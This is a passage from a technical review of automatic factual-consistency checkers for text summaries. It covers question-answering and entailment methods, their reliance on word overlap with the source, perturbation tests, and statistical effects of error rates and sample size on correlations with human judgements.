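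The score falls for the right reason only if the answering model detects that the last two questions have false premises and returns no answer. Even then, the average is 0.60, and five more accurate details in the summary, each with a matching answer, would bring it back to 0.80. Training on SQuAD's unanswerable questions should help a model detect false premises, but those questions are about Wikipedia articles. The model may well fail to detect a premise that is false only because a difference wasn't statistically significant.

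### Generating and answering the questions

QAFactEval's best question generator writes questions of about 17 tokens, compared with about 10 for the others, and copies more of the summary's wording. Fabbri and colleagues think the extra detail helps the answering model understand the question. The weakest generator rewords the summary more and sometimes invents details.

Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on QAGS. The figures are Pearson correlations with human judgements, with each answering model's $F_1$ score on SQuAD in brackets.

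| Version of QAGS | CNN/Daily Mail | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (answering model's $F_1$ 82) | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Weaker answering model (76) | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Stronger answering model (84) | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Weakest question generator | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 5 questions instead of 20 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 50 questions instead of 20 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Exact match instead of shared words | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Using a weaker answering model did not reduce agreement with people, which is evidence against blaming the answering stage. But all three answering models were trained on SQuAD, so the test only compared models that were good at answering questions about Wikipedia with ones that were slightly better. When Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about BBC summaries by hand, they found that QAGS had answered 32.5% of them wrongly from the article and 1.75% wrongly from the summary. The answering stage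 therefore makes many mistakes on news articles, and a higher SQuAD score does not seem to prevent them.

Fabbri and colleagues' test of the answering stage is also incomplete. They varied the model that supplies the answers but not the model that decides whether a question has an answer. Ignoring that decision lowered balanced accuracy from 77.5% to 72.1%, and a version that used only that decision, without comparing answers, reached 73.3%.

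The question-answering model can also fail on ordinary text. One article reports that the band Twisted Sister will play two concerts in honour of a late member, and its summary says "The band will perform two shows." The model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable from the article, which lowered the score of an accurate summary.

The correlation on BBC summaries stayed between 0.15 and 0.21 whatever Wang and colleagues changed. With 239 summaries, the standard error is about 0.06, so differences within that range are probably noise. Better components do help, since QAFactEval reached 0.44 on the same summaries. But it reached 0.68 on the CNN and Daily Mail set, so poor components explain only part of the gap between the two news sets. Neither set of tests includes specialist text, where a question generator or answering model would also have to handle unfamiliar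 terms.

### Comparing the answers

For a story about mummified birds, QAGS generated a question about where the birds had been found. The answer was "six separate catacombs" based on the article and "ancient Egypt" based on the summary. Both are right, but they share no words, so the score is zero. Wang and colleagues found this problem in 8% of 400 questions.

In Fabbri and colleagues' tests, versions of the learned comparison model built on a larger language model outperformed a count of shared words by about six points, but the original, smaller version did no better than the word count.

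Honovich and colleagues tested this stage on conversations. When they compared answers by shared words instead of entailment, Q2's accuracy on replies about Wikipedia topics fell by about four points. They also tested Q2 on conversations that drew on Wikipedia, Washington Post articles and Reddit, where people had rated how well each reply used the supplied information. Q2's Spearman correlation with those ratings was 0.46 with the entailment step and 0.39 without it. So a better comparison helps on other kinds of text, though none of these sources is very technical.

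Comparing answers is probably harder in medicine, where plain-language summaries replace technical terms with everyday ones. One summary in FactPICO has "wisdom teeth" where the abstract has "third molars", and the two phrases share no words. A comparison model trained on general reading tests may not score them as equivalent.

### Averaging, and finding the error

In the made-up trial, correct details diluted the false claim. Kamoi and colleagues found an effect that works against this: a question generated from an inconsistent summary often contains the same error. In the basketball example, "Who beat the Bucks?" has no answer in the source, so the checker marks "the Knicks" as wrong too. The summary deserves a low score, but this lowers its score for the wrong reason.

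In one set of inconsistent BBC summaries, 99% of QAFactEval's questions inherited an error from the summary. The figure was 45% for inconsistent CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which are several sentences long. It would presumably be lower still for a fifteen-sentence summary of a government report, where a single error would be more diluted, but this is an extrapolation because Kamoi and colleagues studied only news summaries.

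Inherited errors make it hard to tell which phrase is wrong, although pointing out errors is one of the main attractions of these checkers. Kamoi and colleagues tested this on phrases that both question-answering checkers had scored. The table gives $F_1$ scores. The word-lookup method checks whether each word of a phrase appears in the article.

| Method | BBC, first set | CNN/Daily Mail | BBC, second set |
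|---|---|---|---|
| Word lookup | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE (entailment) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Word lookup beat both question-answering checkers on all three sets. On the first BBC set, though, the two checkers were better at judging whole summaries, so a good overall score does not mean that the individual answers are reliable.

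To see whether better questions would help, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 of them by hand for 150 summaries, in short, medium and long versions. None of the versions did better than QAFactEval's own questions. Long questions repeated errors from the summaries, and short ones could have several correct answers. If a summary mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, "Where was there heavy rain?" might correctly return "Norfolk and Lincolnshire" from the article. Choosing the best question for each phrase improved the results, but that requires knowing in advance which phrases are wrong. Short questions are probably even more ambiguous for a long medical paper with several patient groups and outcomes.

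Kamoi and colleagues conclude that developers should favour entailment checkers. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, instead changed the questions. For each verb, or noun that describes an event, their method generates questions about one detail at a time and replaces the others with "someone" or "something". In one example, a summary says that a man died of measles, but the article does not establish the cause of death. The method checks "Who died? A man" separately from "How did someone die? From measles". The article supports only the first. Q2's questions, which are built around noun phrases, combine the two details, and only one of its five answers for the whole summary matches the source. The newer method finds support for seven of twelve details.

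An entailment model or a language model then checks each question and answer against the source, so the method is close to an entailment checker. The method could also include a separate question about how the drug reduced mortality, with "significantly" as the answer to check, but averaging the scores would still dilute the error.

### Whole pipelines on medical trials

Joseph and colleagues tested complete checkers on 345 summaries of 115 trial abstracts. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca wrote the summaries, and two senior medical students rated from 1 to 4 how accurately each summary described the patients, the treatment, the comparison group, the outcomes and the results. The table gives Spearman correlations between these ratings and each checker's overall score.

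| Rated element | QAFactEval | QuestEval | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Treatment | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Comparison group | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Outcomes measured | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Results | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Average rating | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Average correlations of 0.41 are far above the near-zero correlations Ramprasad and colleagues found for the same two checkers on medical papers. The abstracts are only about 340 tokens long, roughly the length of a news story, and errors were more common. The ratings also penalise missing information, so they do not measure consistency alone.

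The two checkers do at least as well on results as on the patients or the treatment, which suggests that noun-based questions are not the main problem. Such questions should work worst on results, where a claim depends on comparisons and hedges. But GPT-4's advantage is largest for the comparison group and the results, so the other checkers may be missing something there. Part of that advantage could come from GPT-4's instructions, which closely followed the questions the students had answered.

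The scores also depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. Students gave Alpaca, which copied much of the abstract, an average rating of 3.53, and GPT-4, which reworded it, 3.33. QAFactEval's averages, on a different scale, were 3.68 and 1.98. Some of this penalty was justified, because GPT-4 added 53 false statements and Alpaca added 8, and the students' ratings did not include those. The rest may come from the rewording, which could cause errors when the checker answers its questions or when it compares the answers. The overall scores don't show which step is responsible.

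## Word overlap with the source as the signal being read

QAFactEval scored Alpaca's copied summaries far higher than GPT-4's reworded ones, and GPT-4's extra errors explained only part of the gap. Question-answering and entailment checkers may partly measure how much of the source's wording a summary repeats. This could go unnoticed on news, because people also find fewer errors in summaries that copy more. The same checkers would agree less with people on text where copying and consistency are less closely linked.

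Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, call a trait such as word overlap a spurious correlate if it correlates with human judgement in the usual evaluation data but not in a carefully built test set. A checker depends on the trait if its agreement with people disappears on the test set while its scores still correlate with the trait. For word overlap to explain the lower agreement outside news, copying must be a weaker sign of consistency in specialist text than in news, and the checkers' scores must still correlate with copying in specialist text.

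### Copying and human judgement in three domains

Ramprasad and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's three-word sequences that also occur in the source. This share had a Spearman correlation with the human scores of 0.61 on news, 0.38 on bills and 0.16 on PubMed papers. The best checker in each domain reached 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11 on the same summaries. Counting copied sequences did at least as well as all four checkers in every domain, although with 100 summaries per domain its leads of 0.02 to 0.08 could be due to chance.

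Ramprasad and colleagues report the two sets of figures separately and don't connect them. The parallel rests on only three points, and rare errors could produce both falls, because the PubMed summaries contain too few for a reliable test of any score. Unreliable labels would also affect copying and the checkers alike. When the two readers in each domain marked inconsistent sentences, their Cohen's kappa was 0.65 for news, 0.17 for bills and 0.11 for PubMed. (Kappa tends to be low when errors are rare, so these figures partly reflect the shortage of errors.)

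Copying could explain some of the fall in correlation from news to bills, but probably not all of it. If a checker agreed with people only because it tracked copying, its correlation with people would be roughly its correlation with copying multiplied by copying's correlation with people. If its correlation with copying were also the same on news and bills, its correlation with people on bills would be 62% of that on news, as copying's is. For the four checkers, it was between 33% and 51%. QAFactEval would also need a correlation of 0.95 with copying to reach its 0.58 correlation with people on news, which is hard to believe of a program that asks and answers questions.

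Copying might be a weaker sign of factual consistency in summaries of bills and papers because their typical errors differ from those in news summaries. News summaries often add material, which lowers the share of copied sequences. Summaries of bills and papers more often misread a clause, and these errors can keep most of the source's words. The PubMed summaries also copied the most, especially those by Flan-T5.

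Copying isn't always a weak signal in specialist text, though. In Hsu and colleagues' test on medical reviews, word overlap agreed with the experts better than the entailment checkers did, although the experts probably gave credit for coverage too.

### How closely checkers follow copying in news

Durmus and colleagues compared two entailment checkers, FactCC and DAE, with human ratings of CNN and Daily Mail summaries by 16 systems. They also compared both checkers with density, the average length of the fragments that a summary copies from its article. FactCC had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, and DAE had 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone correlated with the ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC did.

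A partial correlation shows how much agreement remains once copying is held constant. With $r_{CP}$ for the correlation between checker and people, $r_{CD}$ between checker and density, and $r_{DP}$ between density and people,

$$r_{CP\cdot D} = \frac{r_{CP} - r_{CD}\,r_{DP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CD}^2)(1-r_{DP}^2)}}.$$

If density's correlation with people is also about 0.38, DAE's drops from 0.38 to about 0.15. FactCC's drops from 0.36 to about 0.18.

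Durmus and colleagues then tested whether each measure ranked pairs of systems by consistency in the same order as people did. They tested all pairs, then only pairs of systems that reword heavily but that people still rate above 4.5 out of 5. The table gives the percentage of pairs each measure ordered correctly.

| Measure | All pairs | Heavily reworded, mostly consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
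| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| FactCC data, newer model | 77.9 | 27.7 |
| Same model, trained against density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

On the second group, density and the first three checkers all do worse than chance. These systems have similar human ratings, so they are hard to rank by any measure. But the last row shows that copying was part of the problem. For that version, Durmus and colleagues added a component that tries to predict density from the model's internal representation of the text, and trained the model to make this prediction fail. This checker's correlation with density was only 0.28, and it was more than twice as accurate on the difficult pairs as the same model without the extra component.

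The reliance on word overlap may come from the training data. Utama and colleagues cite earlier work in which NLI models tended to treat high word overlap as a sign of entailment. They divided FactCC's human-labelled test set into five groups by overlap. They found that a model trained with their more realistic errors separated consistent from inconsistent summaries better than one trained with FactCC's rule-based errors, and depended less on overlap.

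*Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) reports, however, that summaries which copy more tend to be more consistent. A good checker should therefore correlate with copying to some extent. The paper proposes comparing each summariser with a control that copies equally often.

Another way to hold copying constant is to use only summaries made entirely of copied text. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 of these, produced by 16 systems from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. People found a problem in 30% of them. In one, the fragment "to clean up the trash" follows the statement that more than 200 climbers have died on Everest, which makes it sound as if they died collecting litter. FactCC, DAE and the question-answering checker QuestEval had little or no correlation with the human labels.

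That result is weaker evidence about factual consistency than it looks. The most common problems were pronouns and linking words that had lost their context, and the source still supports most of those summaries. Pronouns that point to the wrong thing and false links between sentences do make a summary inconsistent, but they were labeled in 3.9% and 1.1% of the summaries. With so few clear inconsistencies, even a good checker could have had a low correlation.

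*TRUE* provides the best evidence that checkers use more than word overlap, at least on Wikipedia sentences and news. On its paraphrase dataset and its two sets of BBC summaries, word overlap did no better than guessing, but the three best checkers had ROC AUCs between 69 and 90.

### Whether checkers still follow copying outside news

*What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) found that its faithfulness metrics also correlate with copying on long scientific summaries. But training a summariser to prefer copied text to reworded text improved its scores on these metrics no more than the paper's other training methods did (0.131 against an average of 0.133). The paper suggests that the summariser already favoured copied text, so the training taught it little.

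*A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* compares reliance on copying with unfamiliarity more directly. Six clinicians labelled the medical facts and actions in 245 summary sentences. Three metrics, one of them based on entailment, were tested in versions with different amounts of exposure to medical text. Exposure did not raise the average correlation with the clinicians' error rates, though it should have if unfamiliar language were the main problem. The correlation was 0.50 for the original versions, 0.48 for versions trained on medical text at the last stage, and 0.47 for versions that had seen medical text throughout.

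The researchers attribute much of the original metrics' lead over the adapted versions to the hospital summaries used for training. These reworded the notes heavily, so training on them did less to make the metrics reward copying. On the reworded part of the test set, the adapted versions began to outperform the originals. The originals' lead over the whole set therefore seems to come partly from rewarding copying, which must have been a useful signal in these clinical notes. But copied text could still be wrong. One summary recommended "Rest - as per assessment", copied exactly from an earlier note, although by discharge the patient was gravely ill.

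### Easy and hard cases

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, asked how well checkers do when surface features are no help. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from six features:

- the overlap in word pairs between summary and source
- the share of the summary's names that occur in the source
- the similarity in meaning between summary and source sentences
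- the share of words in the summary that are new
- the share of sentences in the summary that are new
- the ratio of the source's length to the summary's

The training data were mostly news summaries by older systems. Ramprasad and Wallace then ran the network on other datasets, which included dialogues, Reddit posts, answers to questions and clinical text, and sorted the cases into easy, medium and hard. A case is easy if the network is confident and right, hard if it is confident and wrong, and medium otherwise. For example, suppose a summary copies heavily from its source and the network gives it a 95% chance of being consistent. The case is easy if people also judged the summary consistent, and hard if they found an error.

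All six checkers had their highest ROC AUC on easy cases and did worse on hard ones. The two oldest, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, dropped sharply. UniEval, which uses a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary, dropped less, as did MiniCheck and a prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini for a score.

This design makes some drop in accuracy inevitable, because hard cases by definition have misleading surface features, and even a checker that weights overlap sensibly will do worse on them. Texts with wrong human labels will also tend to be classed as hard, because the network may have been right about them. The differences between checkers are therefore more informative than the drop itself, and they suggest that older checkers rely more on surface features. The results pool all the domains, so they don't show whether hard cases are more common outside news.

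### Corrections, harmless edits and copied sentences

Ramprasad and Wallace also changed the summaries and measured how the scores moved. They started with summaries that people had marked inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. A good checker should score the corrected version higher. They also had a GPT-4 model edit the summaries in ways that should not affect consistency, such as paraphrasing, reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms.

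Scores from QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did not meaningfully improve after real corrections. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck did respond to corrections, but their scores sometimes changed as much or more after harmless edits. MiniCheck and UniEval scores often fell when an edit introduced a negation without changing the meaning, as in replacing "mistakenly believed" with a phrase using "did not realize". Only the GPT-4o-mini prompt consistently distinguished corrections from harmless edits.

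When the editing model added an irrelevant sentence from the source to an inconsistent summary without fixing the original error, the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck rose about as much as they did after a real correction, or more.

Adding a copied sentence can raise the score of any checker that averages over sentences. The three-sentence summary in the first SummaC example scored 0.67 because one sentence had no support. A copied fourth sentence with a score near 1 would raise the average to about 0.75. That increase is arguably correct if the score is meant to estimate the share of supported sentences, but wrong if it is meant to decide whether the summary contains an error. This test therefore shows a problem with averaging at least as much as a reliance on word overlap.

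Another test rules out both explanations. Ramprasad and Wallace built the phrase "the document discusses" from word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries, and also wrote a sentence stating that the summary agrees with the document. Neither contains any facts, but adding one of them to a summary raised the same four checkers' scores by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction did. In one hand-picked example, AlignScore's score for a claim about the British release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76. The added wording did not come from the source, so these checkers also respond to surface cues other than copying.

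The added phrases hardly affected the GPT-4o-mini prompt, but the model apparently relied a little on information from its training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia passages, some altered to state something false, with claims that the passage did or did not support. It scored the unsupported claim higher than the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original passages and in 3.1% with the altered ones, where the unsupported claim was the one that is true in the real world.

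### Claims with high and low overlap

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested whether two GPT models and three versions of MiniCheck, all newer checkers, have the same bias. They used a benchmark of 11 datasets and split one into its four parts, giving 14. These include summaries of news, meetings and interviews, answers to experts' questions, Wikipedia claims and descriptions of businesses.

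For each claim, Godbole and Jia calculated the share of its word pairs that also occur in the source. They divided the claims in each kind of task into five groups by this overlap. For each group, they computed the true-positive rate, which is the share of consistent claims that a checker accepts, and the true-negative rate, which is the share of inconsistent claims that it rejects.

In the high-overlap groups, the checkers missed many inconsistent claims, catching only about half in summaries and long answers to questions. In the low-overlap groups, they rejected many consistent claims, so they penalised correct paraphrases. The pattern appeared in several kinds of task, so it isn't confined to news or to older checkers.

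Part of this may be a difference in difficulty. An inconsistent claim that shares nearly all its wording with the source probably differs from it in one small detail, which people could miss too. In uncertain cases, it might also be reasonable for a checker to treat overlap as evidence of consistency, if most high-overlap claims in its training data were consistent. That would work badly on a new kind of text where summarisers copy a clause's wording but get its meaning wrong.

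Long sources can make the bias worse for checkers that, like AlignScore, cut a source into chunks and keep only the best match. To isolate the effect, Godbole and Jia ran the largest MiniCheck model on sources of more than 500 words, once with the whole source and once with chunks of about 500 words. The table gives some of their results as percentages.

| Text | Consistent claims accepted, whole source | Consistent claims accepted, chunks | Inconsistent claims rejected, whole source | Inconsistent claims rejected, chunks |
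|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 92.3 | 83.0 | 24.4 | 37.8 |
| Meeting summaries | 90.6 | 82.0 | 63.7 | 69.6 |
| Answers to experts' questions | 65.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| Business descriptions | 80.9 | 71.5 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | 84.4 | 63.3 | 86.5 | 90.6 |

With chunks, the checker accepted fewer claims of both kinds, much as it would with a higher threshold. Balanced accuracy changed by about three points or less on every dataset except the Wikipedia claims, where it fell from 85.5% to 76.9%.

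To find out which claims changed, Godbole and Jia calculated how much overlap each one loses through chunking. If $R(d,c)$ is the share of word pairs in claim $c$ that occur in document $d$, and $d^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th chunk, the loss is

$$R(d,c) - \max_k R\bigl(d^{(k)},c\bigr).$$

If a claim has ten word pairs, and eight occur somewhere in the document but at most five occur in any one chunk, the loss is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. On 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10% of claims with any loss switched from accepted to rejected. Fewer than 5% switched the other way. On 9 of the 11 datasets, fewer than 10% of claims with no loss changed.

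The text and the human labels are the same in both runs, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the difference. But a chunk that lacks some of a claim's words usually lacks some of its evidence too, and a checker given only that chunk is correct to reject the claim for lack of evidence. The experiment shows that long documents cause this kind of checker to reject sound claims, but not whether the cause is missing words or missing evidence.

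### Seven edits to summaries of fiction, judgments and papers

Mujahid and colleagues applied the editing test to long documents. They used 260 summaries of science-fiction stories, 351 of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights and 100 long answers based on computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each text in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, shortening it, replacing words with synonyms, using a less varied vocabulary, adding an unrelated sentence from the source, and adding negations that were supposed to preserve the meaning. The average scores for the legal summaries were:

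| Checker | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrased | Shortened | Simplified | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

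The large drops in the last column are probably correct. Mujahid and colleagues compared the edited summaries with the originals using an NLI model, which found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, depending on the domain, but in about 5% or less for every other edit. They argue that some contradictions are expected when negations are spread over a whole summary. But in the negated example they print, the edit reverses the original claim that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and a checker should lower its score for that.

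The other columns only partly fit the copying explanation. A sentence taken from the source raised the scores of AlignScore and both SummaC checkers, as expected, but lowered MiniCheck's. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of AlignScore and SummaC-Conv by about a third and left SummaC-ZS's unchanged. Replacing words with synonyms, which should reduce overlap most directly, made little difference to any of them.

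Mujahid and colleagues found that scores were least stable on legal text and most stable on the scientific answers. They measured instability as the average absolute change in score, so that rises and falls would not cancel out. They attribute the instability of legal text to its precise terms and logical structure, and the stability of the scientific answers to repetition among the papers. A simpler explanation may be that AlignScore had more room to fall on the legal summaries, where it averaged 0.52, than on fiction (0.18) or science (0.21). Shortening the summaries lowered it by 0.10 on legal text and 0.07 on fiction, but legal text was more stable relative to its starting score, losing about a fifth while fiction lost more than a third.

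### Why instability is not the same as disagreement

Comparing a checker's scores for a summary and a harmless edit of it can expose a flaw without human labels, because if the scores differ, at least one must be wrong. But agreement with people depends on how scores differ between consistent and inconsistent summaries. A checker that gave every text 0.5 would be perfectly stable but useless. If a checker scored every paraphrased summary exactly 0.14 lower, it would be unstable but would still rank those summaries as well as before, and only its balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold would fall.

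Random instability does reduce correlation, but not by much. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ across summaries and the wording adds random errors with a standard deviation of $e$, a correlation of $r$ falls to

$$r\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

With $s=0.25$ and $e=0.10$, SummaC-Conv's correlation would fall from 0.59 on news to 0.55, but it was 0.30 on bills. Instability could explain a fall that large only if it were systematic, for example if consistent summaries in one domain usually reworded the source and inconsistent ones usually copied it.

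### An experiment to separate copying from unfamiliar text

The studies above vary either word overlap or domain, or let both vary together. To separate the two, researchers could commission four summaries for each of an equal number of news stories and legal bills: one that copies closely and is consistent, one that copies closely but contains an error, and a reworded version of each. Linguists and attorneys would confirm the consistency labels. The checkers would receive only the relevant passages, so that source length did not affect the results.

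The researchers would compute each checker's ROC AUC separately for the copied and the reworded summaries in each domain, so that copying could not help within any of the four groups. If the checkers had relied mainly on word overlap, they would do about equally poorly in all four. If unfamiliar language was the problem, they would do well on both news groups and worse on both groups of bills. If both mattered, the drop in AUC from separating copied and reworded summaries and the drop from news to bills would show how much each contributed.

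With 200 consistent and 200 inconsistent summaries in each of four groups, the standard error of a ROC AUC near chance would be about 0.03, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.10 between domains. Ramprasad and colleagues paid experts about $3,000 to label 300 summaries, 100 in each of three domains. At that rate, labeling all 1,600 summaries would cost roughly $16,000.

An easier first step would use the annotations that Ramprasad and colleagues have already released. These would let anyone calculate how closely each checker's scores track copying in news, bills and medical papers, and how much the scores still agree with people in each domain when copying is held constant. With only 100 summaries per domain, the estimates would be rough, but they would test the second half of the explanation, that checkers' scores continue to track copying when it is no longer a good guide to factual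 consistency.

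## Rare errors, small samples, differing labels and newer summarisers

A checker's correlation with people depends on how many of the texts contain errors, how many texts there are, who labelled them and which programs wrote them, so it can fall even if the checker ranks texts as well as before. Part of the drop outside news could therefore come from how researchers measured agreement rather than from anything in legal or medical text that makes checking harder.

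### How the error rate changes a correlation

Suppose people label each of $n$ summaries consistent or inconsistent, and a share $p$ is labelled inconsistent. The checker has a ROC AUC of $A$, and its scores rank the summaries from 1 (lowest) to $n$, without ties.

1. A consistent summary outranks, on average, half of the other consistent ones and a share $A$ of the inconsistent ones, so its average rank is about $n(1-p)/2 + npA$. By the same reasoning, the average rank of an inconsistent summary is about $np/2 + n(1-p)(1-A)$. The gap between them is $n(A - \tfrac12)$, whatever the value of $p$.
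2. The numbers from 1 to $n$ have a standard deviation of about $n/\sqrt{12}$.
3. The correlation between a yes-or-no label and any set of numbers is the gap between the two group averages, times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, divided by the standard deviation of the numbers.

Putting these together gives the Spearman correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{n(A-\tfrac12)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{n/\sqrt{12}} = (2A-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

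The error rate appears in the formula even though it has no effect on the AUC. These are the correlations for three checkers of fixed quality:

| Share of inconsistent summaries | Perfect checker (AUC 1.00) | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Even a perfect checker cannot reach 1, because people give all the consistent summaries the same label while the checker puts them in some order. (In the example with six summaries A to F, the Spearman correlation was 0.83 against the average ratings. Against the yes-or-no labels it is 0.68.)

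The formula is symmetrical, so very common errors lower a correlation as much as very rare ones. In the FRANK comparison, 43% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries contained errors, as did 92% of the BBC summaries. A perfect checker could therefore reach a correlation of 0.86 on the first set but only 0.47 on the second. FactCC's Spearman correlations of 0.33 and 0.25 on the two sets convert to AUCs of about 0.69 and 0.77, and DAE's 0.24 and 0.28 convert to 0.64 and 0.80. The conversion is rough, partly because the human scores were not all yes-or-no labels, but it suggests that both entailment checkers may have ranked summaries more accurately within the BBC set than within the CNN and Daily Mail set.

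### Bills and PubMed papers again

In the study by Ramprasad and colleagues, QAFactEval's scores had a correlation with human judgements of 0.58 on news, 0.27 on bills and 0.09 on PubMed papers. A checker with an AUC of 0.80 would have a correlation as low as 0.09 only if fewer than 1% of the summaries contained errors.

Ramprasad and colleagues don't report how many PubMed summaries contained an error, but their agreement figures come close to giving it. The two doctors gave the same verdict on 85% of the summaries, and Cohen's kappa was 0.15. Kappa is $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance, so $P_e$ must be about 0.82. If each doctor flagged the same share $q$ of the summaries, then $P_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and $q$ is about 10%. Since the doctors disagreed on 15% of the summaries, at least one of them flagged about 17%, and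 both flagged only about 2%. (The same calculation for single sentences gives 4.1%. That fits the reported average of 0.16 inconsistent sentences out of 4.01.)

Rarity alone therefore cannot explain the correlation of 0.09, because errors were more than ten times as common as that explanation requires. The formula predicts that the correlation would have been about 0.44 if QAFactEval had ranked the PubMed summaries as well as it ranked the news summaries.

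The human score in this study was not a yes-or-no label but the average share of sentences that the readers marked. That changes little. If a share $1-p$ of the summaries tie with no errors and all the others have different scores, a perfect checker can reach

$$\sqrt{1-(1-p)^3} = \sqrt{3p(1-p) + p^3}.$$

The finer scale adds only the $p^3$ term, which is 0.005 when $p$ is 17%. This term is larger on news, which lowers the prediction for PubMed slightly, to 0.42.

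Disagreement between the readers has a larger effect. A metric's correlation with a noisy score is roughly its correlation with a noise-free score times the square root of the noisy score's reliability. The reliability of two readers' average score is about $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.72 for news, 0.54 for bills and 0.26 for PubMed. The table shows the correlation QAFactEval would have on each domain if it were as good there as on news.

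| | News | Bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries flagged by at least one reader | 45% | 47% | 17% |
| Cohen's kappa for whole summaries | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Expected correlation, allowing for the error rate | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Expected correlation, allowing for disagreement too | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Observed correlation | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The error rate and the disagreement together could explain about two-thirds of the drop on PubMed papers but only about a quarter of the drop on bills.

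Readers sometimes disagree because they notice different errors. One news summary credited a prize-winning book to "Jeffrey Silberman" and called the award a prize for the best book in the English language. The article gave neither the first name nor that description of the prize. Both readers marked the sentence as inconsistent, but one objected to the name and the other to the description of the prize. If the sentence had contained only one of these errors, they might well have disagreed.

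### What 100 summaries can show

Each correlation in this study rests on 100 summaries, two for each of 50 documents. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the standard formula for a confidence interval. For a Spearman correlation $r$ on $n$ summaries, the 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{1+r^2/2}}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

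The second row below treats the two summaries of a document as independent. The third treats the second summary as adding no information, which leaves 50 observations.

| | News | Bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 95% interval, 100 summaries | 0.42 to 0.71 | 0.07 to 0.45 | -0.11 to 0.28 |
| 95% interval, 50 summaries | 0.34 to 0.75 | -0.01 to 0.51 | -0.19 to 0.36 |

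The truth is probably in between, because two summaries of the same bill share a source that may be easy or hard to check, and the same two attorneys read both.

With 100 independent summaries, the gap between news and bills is statistically significant ($p \approx 0.01$), but with 50 it just misses significance ($p \approx 0.08$). The gap between bills and PubMed papers is not significant at either sample size. On PubMed, the interval for 100 summaries just includes the 0.27 expected from rare errors and disagreement. The PubMed result is therefore compatible with a checker that is as good on medical papers as on news, and also with one that is useless on them. All four checkers did worse outside news, but they scored the same summaries against the same human labels, so their results are not four separate pieces of evidence.

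These intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, and Deutsch and colleagues found that the scores in their summarisation datasets generally were not. They recommend estimating the interval by resampling, which means drawing many new samples from the data with replacement and recomputing the correlation each time. In simulations with a metric of summary quality, they checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the correlation on new documents and new summarisers. It did so 58% to 73% of the time when they resampled only the documents, and 82% to 98% of the time when they resampled both documents and summarisers. Ramprasad and colleagues used two summarisers, which is too few to resample, so their figures are weak evidence of how the checkers would do on summaries by a third.

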